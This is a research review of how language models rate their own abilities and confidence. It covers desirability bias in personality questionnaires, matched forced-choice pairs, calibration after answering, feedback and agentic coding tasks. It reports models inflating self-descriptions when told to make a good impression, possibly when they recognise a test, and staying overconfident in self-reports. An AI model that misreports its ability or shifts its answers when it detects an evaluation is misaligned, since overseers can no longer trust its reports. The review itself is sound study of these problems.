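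A long conversation may change a model's answers even if it contains no further test items. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and completed a questionnaire about eating disorder symptoms. Over nine neutral exchanges, the scores rose in four of five models. Higher scores mean worse symptoms, so these models were not shifting toward more flattering answers. But *Stable Personas* (2026) found that models' reports about the characters they were playing hardly changed between the 6th and 18th turns, even though observers rated the strongest characters as less pronounced by the end. A test with a long questionnaire therefore also needs a comparison condition that uses neutral filler.

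### Choosing between equally flattering statements

If a model's answers are too favourable, a tester can ask questions whose possible answers are equally flattering. In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent compares two statements instead of rating each one. Li, Shi and colleagues tried this format on six models in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*. The format alone does not prevent flattering answers, because the respondent can pick whichever statement sounds better.

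Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, therefore matched the statements in each pair for desirability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable each statement was on a scale from 1 to 9. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, the models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. The researchers then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. One pair is "Pay attention to details" (8.17) and "Enjoy thinking about things" (8.10). The respondent indicates on a seven-point scale which statement is more accurate and by how much.

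Simple algebra shows why matching helps. Let u be how strongly a statement appeals to the respondent as an accurate description, and let b be the extra appeal it gains from being desirable when the respondent wants to make a good impression. An ordinary rating depends on u + b, so it rises with b. A comparison of a left-hand and a right-hand statement depends on the difference:

(u_right + b) − (u_left + b) = u_right − u_left.

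The extra appeal cancels if it is the same for both statements.

Okada and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known personalities, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The researchers divided the average change in a trait by the SD of that change across the 50 people. For example, if an average rise of 0.6 had an SD of 0.5, the effect would be 1.2. (This is a different SD from the one in the 2024 study, so the two sets of effects are not comparable.)

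With ordinary ratings, instructing the models to make a good impression produced more favourable scores for all five traits in all nine models, and the average effect was above 0.5 in most of them. The matched pairs reduced the effect in every model, typically to below 0.5 and often to nearly zero, but some models still gave noticeably more favourable answers.

However, the pairs gave a less accurate picture of the people the models were playing. The correlation between the estimated and assigned traits was generally lower than with ratings, although it mostly stayed above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the assigned trait explains only a quarter of the variation in the estimates. The lower accuracy may be partly because pairs provide less data, since the same 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

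These results show that recent models can easily make their answers more flattering, but not that they do so without being told to. Both sets of instructions mentioned a personality questionnaire. If recognising the questionnaire had already led the models to inflate their "honest" answers, the comparison would have missed it. The experiment did not vary the number or order of the items, so it cannot replace a repeat of the 2024 comparison on current models.

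### From personality to ability

Personality items are not ratings of capability. Conscientiousness is the trait closest to reliability, and it includes statements such as "Complete tasks successfully". GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose more than any other in the 2024 study, but a model that agrees more strongly that it completes tasks might not raise its estimate of how many statistics problems it can solve.

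The effect would carry over only if the probes made the model more likely to recognise an assessment. Five statistics problems could come from a test or from a student who needs help with homework. Salecha and colleagues suspect their findings apply to questionnaires about as well known as the Big Five, but say the bias may not appear with less familiar ones. The global question could also reveal the assessment by itself, since few users ask what percentage of university-level problems a model can solve. In that case, the baseline rating would already include the effect, and the probes would add little.

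One answer would also have to be clearly favourable. A low neuroticism score looks better than a high one, but a model that rates its success at 95% may seem either capable or boastful. If its training rewarded it for admitting limitations, it might lower its rating when it recognises a test.

The AI system in the statistics example gives 88% after easy problems and 65% after hard ones. Recognizing a test cannot alone explain this difference, because both sets look equally like a test and recognition should move both ratings in the same direction. If recognition adds 5 points to each rating, the content of the easy problems raises the rating by 3 points and the content of the hard ones lowers it by 20. The difference between hard and easy problems is still −23 points, but each shift from baseline combines the effects of recognition and content.

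Matched pairs would be hard to use for a global self-assessment. A tester could learn something about a model's relative strengths by asking whether "I solve most probability problems" or "I solve most regression problems" describes it better. But a model that solves 90% of both kinds might give the same answer as one that solves 60% of both.

A better approach is to test recognition directly. The tester could tell the model in half of the conversations that it is taking part in an assessment, and precede the global question with five personality items in half of each group. The table shows the average ratings that recognition would predict, using invented numbers:

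| Before the global question | Assessment not mentioned | Assessment mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 84% |
| Five personality items | 84% | 84% |

Here, the items have no effect when the model already knows that it is being assessed. If they still raised the rating from 84% to 88%, something else would have to be involved, such as the influence of the model's own flattering answers. The tester should also ask the model what the questions are for, to check that the items do make it more likely to recognise an assessment. This should be done in separate copies of the conversations, because asking before the global question could reveal the questions' purpose.

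## How models rate themselves after answering without being told the results

A model learns nothing about its ability by answering personality items, because they have no correct answers. When it answers statistics problems, its attempts stay in the conversation, so if it can recognise a weak attempt, it has some evidence about how well it is doing even if nobody marks its work.

The experiments that come closest to testing whether models use this evidence compared chatbots with people. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave both groups the same five tasks and asked them how many answers they had got right.

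### Guessing twenty drawings

The third task was a game like Pictionary. Five amateur artists each drew the same 25 words, with 20 seconds for each drawing. Each player saw one artist's drawings and guessed the words. The first five drawings were practice, and players learned the correct answers. Players then predicted how many of the remaining 20 they would get right (the prospective estimate). They guessed all 20 without feedback, rated their confidence in each guess from 0% to 100%, and finally estimated how many they had gotten right (the retrospective estimate).

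In the human group, 164 people played once each. In May and June 2024, the researchers also ran the game 30 times with each of two models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, uploading the drawings as images.

On average, people predicted they would identify 13.1 of the 20 drawings correctly, got 12.4 right and afterwards estimated 12.9. GPT-4 predicted 13.2 and got 12.5 right, but afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini predicted 10.0 and got only 0.9 right, but afterwards estimated 14.4.

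Gemini's confidence in single guesses was still somewhat informative. Correct guesses usually had higher confidence than wrong ones (AUROC 0.74), although this figure is based on only about 28 correct guesses out of 600. A model can therefore have some sense of which answers are better and still badly misjudge how many are correct.

### Trivia questions

The fourth task had 22 trivia questions about quantities, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The fifth had 30 questions about an unnamed American university, including whether the most expensive jacket in its bookstore cost more than $125. The researchers chose this subject because the data were not online. For each task, they tested 110 people and ran 100 conversations with each of four models. Each task began with three practice questions with feedback.

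These are the average numbers of correct answers that people and models predicted, achieved and estimated afterwards:

| Task | Who answered | Predicted | Actual | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 drawings | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | GPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
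| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

The models' estimates rose in eight of the ten comparisons and fell in two, both from Claude 3.5 Haiku. People's estimates fell in all three tasks, which fits the older finding that people estimate fewer correct answers than their confidence in individual answers implies.

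Raising an estimate after answering can make it more accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted too low a score on the trivia questions, so its higher estimate afterwards was closer to its actual score. A fairer test is whether the estimate moved toward the actual score. It moved toward the actual score in all four comparisons with Claude models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate went too far and ended up less accurate. It moved away from the actual score in all six comparisons with GPT and Gemini models, although GPT-4o's estimates hardly changed.

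Cash and colleagues conclude that people generally learn about their performance by doing a task, while most of the models did not. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) goes further and describes this as a limitation that people do not have. The evidence about people is weaker than this suggests. The average gap between people's estimates and their scores fell from 2.95 to 2.36 in the drawing game, but did not change significantly on the trivia questions, and the improvement on the university questions was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). On the trivia questions, people thought they had got 9.7 out of 22 right, fewer than they could expect from tossing a coin. Perhaps people simply lose confidence after difficult questions, which makes their estimates more accurate when they started out overconfident.

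The same doubt applies to Haiku, the only model whose estimates became more accurate in both of its tasks. Its AUROC on the trivia questions was 0.48, about what random confidence ratings would produce, so it probably did not lower its estimated total by identifying which answers were wrong.

### The two prediction tasks

The first two studies asked for predictions of future events and collected estimates of accuracy only after the predictions, so they cannot show whether the estimates changed. But they show that an overall estimate made after a series of answers can be accurate. ChatGPT-3.5 predicted the winners of American football games in nine weeks of the 2023–24 season and estimated that 67.1% of its predictions would be correct; 66.4% were. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, estimated 65.7% over ten weeks, but only 56.7% were correct. The 502 human participants estimated 58.7% and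 got 60.6% right.

For the 2024 Oscars, 106 people predicted the winners in nine categories, and two models each did so 15 times. On average, Gemini 1.0 Ultra estimated that it got 6.1 predictions right, and it did get 6.1 right. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated 5.8 and got 5.2 right, while people estimated 4.3 and got 3.7 right. But all 15 conversations with each model covered the same nine awards, so one surprising winner could have made a well-calibrated model look overconfident in every conversation.

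This problem affects the later studies too. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that a hundred conversations with one model are more alike than the answers of a hundred people. The small differences between a model's ratings are fairly certain for the set of questions used, but might not hold for a different set.

### Would newer models do better?

The last conversations took place in March 2025, and the researchers used the best free versions available. All of these models are old by October 2026. Claude also differed from the others, so it would be risky to extend the results to an untested model.

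The study of confidence and difficulty by Michael and colleagues gives a reason to expect improvement. In their lifespan task, the model guesses the age at which a person died and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables give the best success rate anyone could achieve. When this rate fell by 10 percentage points, overconfidence grew by about 7 points on average in six chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, so their confidence fell by only about 3 points. In five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, overconfidence grew by less than 2 points.

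This suggests that reasoning models may lower their ratings by a more appropriate amount after hard problems. But the lifespan task makes its difficulty obvious, since the question states how close the guess must be. A model reviewing five ungraded derivations has to work out how hard the problems were and find its own mistakes.

### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

No published experiment on a 2025 or 2026 model seems to compare overall self-assessment with and without targeted probes while keeping the self-assessment question the same. Yin and colleagues came close, but they asked for expected accuracy when there was no history and for the share of correct answers when there was one.

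The studies by Cash and colleagues also differ from such an experiment. The question after the task was about a particular list of answers rather than ability in a domain. Each player made its prediction after completing a practice round and learning the results, so the prediction was not a baseline rating. Since the models rated their confidence in each answer, a final estimate might reflect those ratings as well as the answers.

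A more basic problem is that the first rating is itself an earlier answer, which may influence the second rating. GPT-4o predicted 17.1 correct answers on the trivia questions and estimated 17.2 afterwards. This could mean that answering 22 questions had no effect on its assessment of itself, or that it lowered that assessment but GPT-4o largely repeated its earlier number.

To separate these explanations, a tester needs conversations in which the model gives no first rating, and conversations in which neutral filler replaces the problems. The table continues the statistics example with invented numbers:

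| When the tester asks the global question | Five hard problems | Neutral filler |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 80%, then 74% | 80%, then 79% |
| Only after | 65% | 78% |

A tester who ran only the conversations in the top left would find that the problems lowered the rating by 6 points. The bottom row shows that they lower it by 13 points when the model has no earlier rating to repeat, so asking for a first rating hides about half of the effect.

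A comparison with filler is necessary because a longer conversation can change a model's confidence without adding relevant information. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared informative hints with uninformative placebo hints. Confidence changed significantly after informative hints in 27 of 40 comparisons, and after placebo hints in 18. Some methods of measuring confidence, especially asking the model to state it, could show an increase just because the conversation had continued.

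*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found a related effect on confidence in partial solutions. Models gave the maximum rating to a larger share of problems in every altered context than in the baseline. The researchers did not check whether these higher ratings were accurate, and each rating concerned a single problem. Still, the results suggest that unrelated text may affect how a model rates itself.

A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of answering the questions from the effect of just seeing them. GPT-4 may have raised its estimate because the 20 drawings looked easier than it expected, regardless of how it rated its own guesses.

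### What a model can learn by answering

A model has more information for estimating its success after an attempt than before it. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models to state both estimates, defines the earlier estimate as the probability of success given only the problem. The later one also takes into account the model's reasoning and answer, which may contain signs of failure.

However, this extra information does not by itself justify a higher average. By the rules of probability,

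average of P(correct | problem, attempt) over possible attempts = P(correct | problem).

Suppose a model predicts that it will solve 70% of a set of statistics problems. After trying them, it assigns 90% confidence to the half of its attempts that went smoothly and 50% to the other half. Its ratings now separate the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones, but the average is still 70%, so its estimate of its overall ability at statistics hasn't risen.

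If a model's original expectation was wrong, its average estimate should move towards the truth. That can justify the rise in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's trivia estimate. GPT-4 had already predicted slightly more correct drawings than it achieved, so good information about its guesses should have lowered its estimate a little on average, but the estimate rose by 2.8 drawings.

Models often rate their confidence in a single answer more accurately after giving it. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence of open and closed models before and after they answered each of 1,800 questions per domain. In nearly all settings, the later ratings were better calibrated and better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. The gains were mostly modest and largest in mathematics, probably because working through a problem gives the model more information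 for judging its answer. This is evidence against the idea that answering simply inflates confidence.

For longer tasks the benefit is less consistent. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for their confidence throughout tasks that allowed up to 70 uses of software tools, and again after they submitted an answer. Only four of the ten distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better at the end than after the first step. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became significantly less so.

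These results are compatible with the rises that Cash and colleagues observed, because confidence in one answer and an estimated total are different judgments. A model could get better at ranking its answers and still overestimate how many are correct. The wording can also matter. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures confidence after an answer by showing the model the question and its response, with the label "Your answer" above the response. Other experiments suggest that such a label may raise confidence.

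### The same answer from the model or from the user

The main experiment in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented in the user's message.

The researchers took questions from the MMLU benchmark and inserted each of the four options in turn, so that the model had to judge wrong answers as well as right ones. They measured confidence in three ways: by the probability the model gave to the answer being true, by asking for a percentage, and by asking for a rating from "very low" to "very high". These are the average increases in confidence when the answer appeared as the model's own:

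| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| Verbal rating | 27 points | 22 points |

A general tendency to agree with users cannot explain this, because it would raise confidence in the user's answers instead. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is good. Models sometimes rated a wrong answer close to 0% when it came from the user but as high as 60% when it appeared as their own.

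The effect varies widely by model and task. With stated percentages on MMLU, the increase was 35 points for Qwen3-30B but less than 2 for Llama-3.1-70B. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, Qwen3-30B's increase was below 1 point, although the average across the six models was 10.

Over 20 answers, an increase of 18 points would add 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 to the number that the model expects to be correct. The estimates for the drawing game rose by 2.8 in GPT-4 and 4.4 in Gemini, so an increase of that size could explain all of GPT-4's rise and most of Gemini's. It may not be the cause, because the experiment used different models and never measured confidence before an answer. Most of the inserted options were also answers that the model would not have chosen, so rating them differs from judging its own work.

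A tester can move the model's answer into the user's message before asking how likely the answer is to be correct. In the experiment, this reduced the calibration error for stated percentages on MMLU by 18 points on average, so it can help the tester estimate how many probes the model solved. It is less useful for the global question, because if the model treats the attempts as the user's, they give it no reason to adjust its rating of itself.

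The chat format also accounts for only part of the miscalibration. The researchers measured calibration error using the probabilities that models gave to the four options. Instruction tuning increased this error by 13 points on average, and putting the question into chat format added about 3 more. Fixing the attribution therefore leaves much of the miscalibration in place.

### Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

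In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence, such as "90% confident", is closer to a willingness to stand by its answer than to a probability of being correct.

In the first phase of the experiment, a model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence. It had not yet been told that it would have to make a decision. In the second phase, it was given its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or withhold it and say "I don't know." Four models without hidden reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B) did this on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

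Kumaran calculated how well confidence predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness, and subtracted:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

Suppose confidence scores 0.75 at predicting which answers the model will show and 0.60 at predicting which ones are correct. Confidence is then better at predicting the shown answers, by a gap of 0.15.

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Range of the gap | Median gap |
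|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in ten verbal classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

(The median for numbers leaves out one combination in which almost every rating was 100.) The models' stated confidence was a better guide to what they would do than to whether they were right. The probability a model gave its chosen option, which users normally cannot see, was a better guide to correctness and had almost no gap.

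Even if stated confidence is a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness, it could be a better predictor of the model's decision to give or withhold an answer than of correctness. If the model withholds every answer whose confidence is below some threshold, confidence will predict the decision almost perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance. Noise that affects both the rating and the decision might leave a similar remainder, so evidence from inside the models is important too.

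In the two Gemma models, activations recorded just after the answer, before any mention of withholding answers, contained information about the model's later decision to give or withhold it. The activation directions related to this decision and to correctness were nearly at right angles. In Gemma 4, pushing the activations along a direction related to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answers. The difference between predicting decisions and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models on four benchmarks.

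If so, the AI system's high confidence after five problems in the statistics example could reflect how readily it stands by its work. Models differed widely in this, withholding between 6% and 83% of their answers across the eight combinations. But the experiment did not measure confidence before the first answer, so it does not show whether answering makes a model more willing to stand by its work or whether it would have been just as willing beforehand.

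### Asking about effort and ability

A tester can also ask about things other than confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models rate seven things from 1 to 10 after each task: effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to goals, and confidence. The 38 tasks covered eight domains, from coding to understanding people, in a standard and a hard set. The researchers reversed the effort ratings when predicting success, since a task that takes more effort is more likely to go wrong.

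They compared the best of these ratings for each model with confidence alone. The average gains in AUROC were:

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Open | +0.08 | +0.09 |

These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best rating after seeing the results. The effect is probably small, since there were about 400 samples per domain at each level of difficulty. The best rating was usually effort or ability, while pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals added almost nothing by themselves.

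Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings. On hard tasks, confidence ratings remained far too high, even in larger models, while effort ratings stayed closer to actual performance. This may be because admitting effort does not sound like admitting failure, so a model may have less of a habit of giving the most favourable answer. The experiments did not test this explanation.

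Effort ratings may reflect the particular model as well as the task. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, and the ratings still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the length of the prompt and response. The ratings of effort, ability and the other competence dimensions also mostly remained useful after the researchers adjusted for independent ratings of task difficulty.

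There are several cases in which these ratings help little:

- On tasks that mainly require recalling facts, confidence and ability were more useful than effort. A model can fail to know a fact without doing any work.
- More elaborate ways of asking about confidence sometimes removed the advantage. For GPT-5.2 mini, ability ratings had an AUROC of 0.89, and so did confidence when the model first listed four possible answers.
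- Averaging all seven ratings was worse than using confidence alone. Combining them with a trained statistical model did improve predictions, but this requires a supply of marked answers.

The researchers also tested whether thinking about effort beforehand helped models decide which hard questions to skip. They scored these decisions with F1, which is high only if a model skips most of the questions it would get wrong and few of those it would get right. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.32 with no instruction to reflect and 0.59 when it considered effort. Gemini 3 Flash rose only from 0.04 to 0.07, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.13 to 0.06. Gemini's ratings before the task became more informative, but it made little use of them when deciding what to skip.

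An effort rating must be converted before it can be used to estimate success. Suppose that, in a marked test, a model solved 75% of the statistics problems it rated 4 to 6 for effort and 40% of those it rated 7 to 10. If it rates the five hard probes 8, 9, 7, 8 and 5, its expected success rate is (4 × 40% + 75%) / 5 = 47%. The tester could give the model this figure before asking the global question, to use instead of its own impression of the five attempts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues collected ratings for one task at a time, so it is unknown whether this would improve a rating of the whole domain.

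## How models revise their self-assessment when told they succeeded or failed

A model may be right to leave its self-rating alone when nobody marks its answers, because its own impression of them can be poor evidence. Marks are better evidence, and the rating should reflect them. By the simple benchmark for warranted updates, five known failures on randomly drawn statistics problems should lower a rating of 80% to 64%, so a model that still answers 80% is in error.

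The most detailed evidence on how models respond when told whether they succeeded comes from three programming experiments by Barkan and colleagues. Programming suits this purpose because automatic tests can determine whether a solution works.

### Estimates before any feedback

The first experiment measured how models predict their own success before they learn any results. It used the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a task and, under instructions not to solve it, estimated its chance of succeeding in a single attempt. The prompt included a warning that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model then attempted the same task in a separate conversation.

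Despite the warning, every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate, so each had an error that feedback could correct. Most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve and which they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling these tasks apart, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

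### Nine contracts with known results

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 if the code failed any test. For each offer, the model stated its likelihood of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. The offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the conversation.

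Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from two pools: 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced the tasks that did not fit these pools. Each contract therefore had a 50% chance of being solvable, whatever had come before. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

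GPT-4.1's average estimate and acceptance rate barely changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became somewhat less overconfident, and its acceptance rate fell sharply, to about 50% by the fifth contract. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also lowered their estimates and earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. No one seems to have repeated this experiment on models released in 2026.

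Every model's average estimate was still above 50% at the ninth contract. That is not necessarily a mistake after so few results. Suppose a model starts at 80%, with the weight of 20 earlier tasks, then accepts eight contracts and completes four. The benchmark gives

(16 + 4) / (20 + 8) = 71%.

If the starting estimate has the weight of only five tasks, the revised estimate is 8/13, or 62%. An average that does not change at all is harder to justify.

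The averages also combine different histories. In the same example, the estimate should be 57% after eight failures and 86% after eight successes. An average over all 512 sequences does not distinguish a model that lowered its estimates because of its failures from one that became more cautious as the conversation went on. The instructions encouraged caution by describing past failures as a sign of overconfidence and by reminding the model before every new offer to reflect on earlier results. Comparing estimates after mostly successful and mostly unsuccessful histories would help separate the two explanations.

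A model also received no feedback on the contracts it declined, so if it became too cautious, it would get little evidence of this.

### Why acceptance can fall while confidence hardly moves

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profits rose although its AUROC, which measures how well it tells solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, did not. It made better use of the ability it already had. In an invented example, a model receives 100 offers, half of them solvable. If it declines only the four that look worst, all of them unsolvable, it completes 50 contracts, fails 46 and earns $4. If it accepts only the 50 that look best, it might complete 35, fail 15 and earn $20. It ranks the tasks in the same order in both cases, so its AUROC is the same.

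A small drop in confidence can cause a large drop in acceptance if many of a model's estimates are close to the threshold below which it declines a contract. With equal gains and losses, a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. Barkan and colleagues inferred thresholds from the models' decisions and found that all the models were risk-averse, requiring a chance of success higher than 50%. A threshold of 75%, for instance, fits a contractor for whom losing a dollar matters three times as much as gaining one, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

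Suppose a model with this threshold gives ten contracts the following chances of success:

70, 76, 77, 78, 79, 80, 81, 82, 84 and 93%.

Suppose a model accepts a task only if it estimates its chance of success at above 75%, and it accepts nine out of ten tasks. After some failures, it lowers every estimate by 5 points, which leaves only four above 75%. Its average estimate falls from 80% to 75%, but its acceptance rate falls from 90% to 40%.

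A single threshold for each level of accumulated profit correctly predicted nearly all of the models' decisions. The researchers concluded that the models decide roughly rationally but start from estimates that are too high. Two details of the prompts weaken this conclusion. The prompt told models to decline any contract on which they were not confident, so a high threshold may partly reflect that instruction. The models also wrote their estimate just before their decision in the same response, which could have made the decision match the estimate.

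### A record of past scores

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, tested whether a record of earlier results improves a model's confidence in answers to new questions. Each model first played 50 rounds of a game with four-option questions about common misconceptions. It gave an answer and a confidence c, and received a score:

correct: 30 × log₂(4c)

wrong: 30 × log₂(4(1 − c) / 3).

At 25% confidence, which is the chance of guessing correctly, the score is zero either way. At 90%, a correct answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, the gain is 60 but the loss is 187. Under this rule, a model gets the highest expected score by reporting its true probability of being correct.

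The researchers then put the record of the game at the start of each new prompt. It listed every answer, confidence and score, along with running averages and verdicts such as "You are currently overconfident." They tested the record with and without an instruction to reason step by step. These are averages over four models and three benchmarks:

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
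|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 31.1 points | 0.64 |
| Record of the game | 62.6% | 27.9 points | 0.66 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 16.6 points | 0.69 |
| Both | 77.4% | 13.0 points | 0.68 |

The record lowered the calibration error by 3 to 4 points, whether or not the model reasoned first. Reasoning lowered it far more, but largely because it improved the answers. Llama-3.1-8B solved 13% of the word problems in GSM8K without reasoning and 85% with it, so its high confidence became roughly accurate.

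The record alone reduced the error by 6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 4 in Gemma-3-27B, 2 in o3-mini and 1 in gpt-oss-20B. AUROC, which measures discrimination, rose in the first two models and fell in the other two. As in the contract experiment, feedback changed models' overall confidence more reliably than it helped them recognise which answers were wrong.

Even the record's largest effect was probably too small. Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence on GSM8K without reasoning fell from about 96% to 89%, judging by its accuracy and calibration error. In a typical game, its confidence had averaged 83% and its accuracy 65%, so it had been overconfident by 18 points. The game's questions had nothing to do with mathematics, though, so it is unclear how much of that overconfidence the model should have expected on GSM8K.

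When the models also reasoned, a record of 10 rounds worked about as well as one of 50, and 100 rounds sometimes made calibration worse. Fang and colleagues suggest that a model's bias is stable enough to show up in a few rounds. The models may instead have responded to the printed verdict that they were overconfident, which does not require much data. Testing the models with the verdicts removed, or with another model's record, would help decide between these explanations.

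### Signs of failure during long tasks

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. After each tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Nobody told it the result, but it could see error messages and the output of its own commands.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a long task can have many valid solution paths, so it is often unclear whether a single step is correct. It therefore makes sense to study a model's estimates of eventual success. The paper also warns against pooling estimates from all stages of a task. If unsuccessful attempts last longer and confidence falls at every step, low confidence will predict failure even in a model that cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one.

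All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination (measured by AUROC). But it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and AUROC eventually fell below its starting value. GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, was the only one that became much less overconfident. Four models had better discrimination by the end, all of them from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning).

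The Sonnet models became more overconfident here, even though they had learned from results in the contract experiment. Perhaps a message that the code failed is hard to misread, while an error halfway through a task can look like progress towards finding the fault.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They had a second agent, running on the same model, review each attempt after a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps. These are its average estimates of success:

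| Model | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Confidence fell this time, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 46 points in successful attempts and 38 in failed ones. Average confidence became more accurate for GPT and Gemini, but the size of the fall was little help in predicting which attempts would fail. Reviewers who saw only a finished solution estimated 73%, 77% and 61%, so unfinished work may simply look less promising.

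The difference from the Sonnet results could be due to the different models, the harder tasks or the separate reviewer. The mid-task prompt also included a question about "signs of confusion", which may have encouraged doubt.

An explicit failure message does not always work as evidence either. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined six small models after a failed tool call and its error message had appeared in the conversation. When the models always wrote their most likely next words, they produced the exact call that had failed in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failed attempt. Most of the increase came from copying text already in the conversation. The experiment measured actions rather than self-ratings, but copying might also explain why GPT-4.1's estimates barely changed, since its earlier estimates stayed in the conversation.

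### Praise and criticism

A user may react warmly or angrily without revealing whether an answer was right. Whether praise is evidence depends on when the user gives it. Suppose a model thinks an answer has an 80% chance of being correct. If the user praises 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, praise should raise this to

0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 86%.

If the user praises 90% of answers whether they are right or wrong, the probability should stay at 80%.

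In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested phrases that contain almost no information about results. They wrote 18 additions to a task prompt, six encouraging, six provocative and six critical. Examples are "Your correct answer is much appreciated!", "Show me the right answer." and "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." They also measured GPT-3.5's self-efficacy, meaning its stated belief in its ability to do the task.

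Self-efficacy was fairly stable across the encouraging phrases but varied widely across the provocative and critical ones. Two provocative phrases and one critical phrase lowered it sharply at every level of task difficulty. This part of the study tested only GPT-3.5, so newer models may respond differently.

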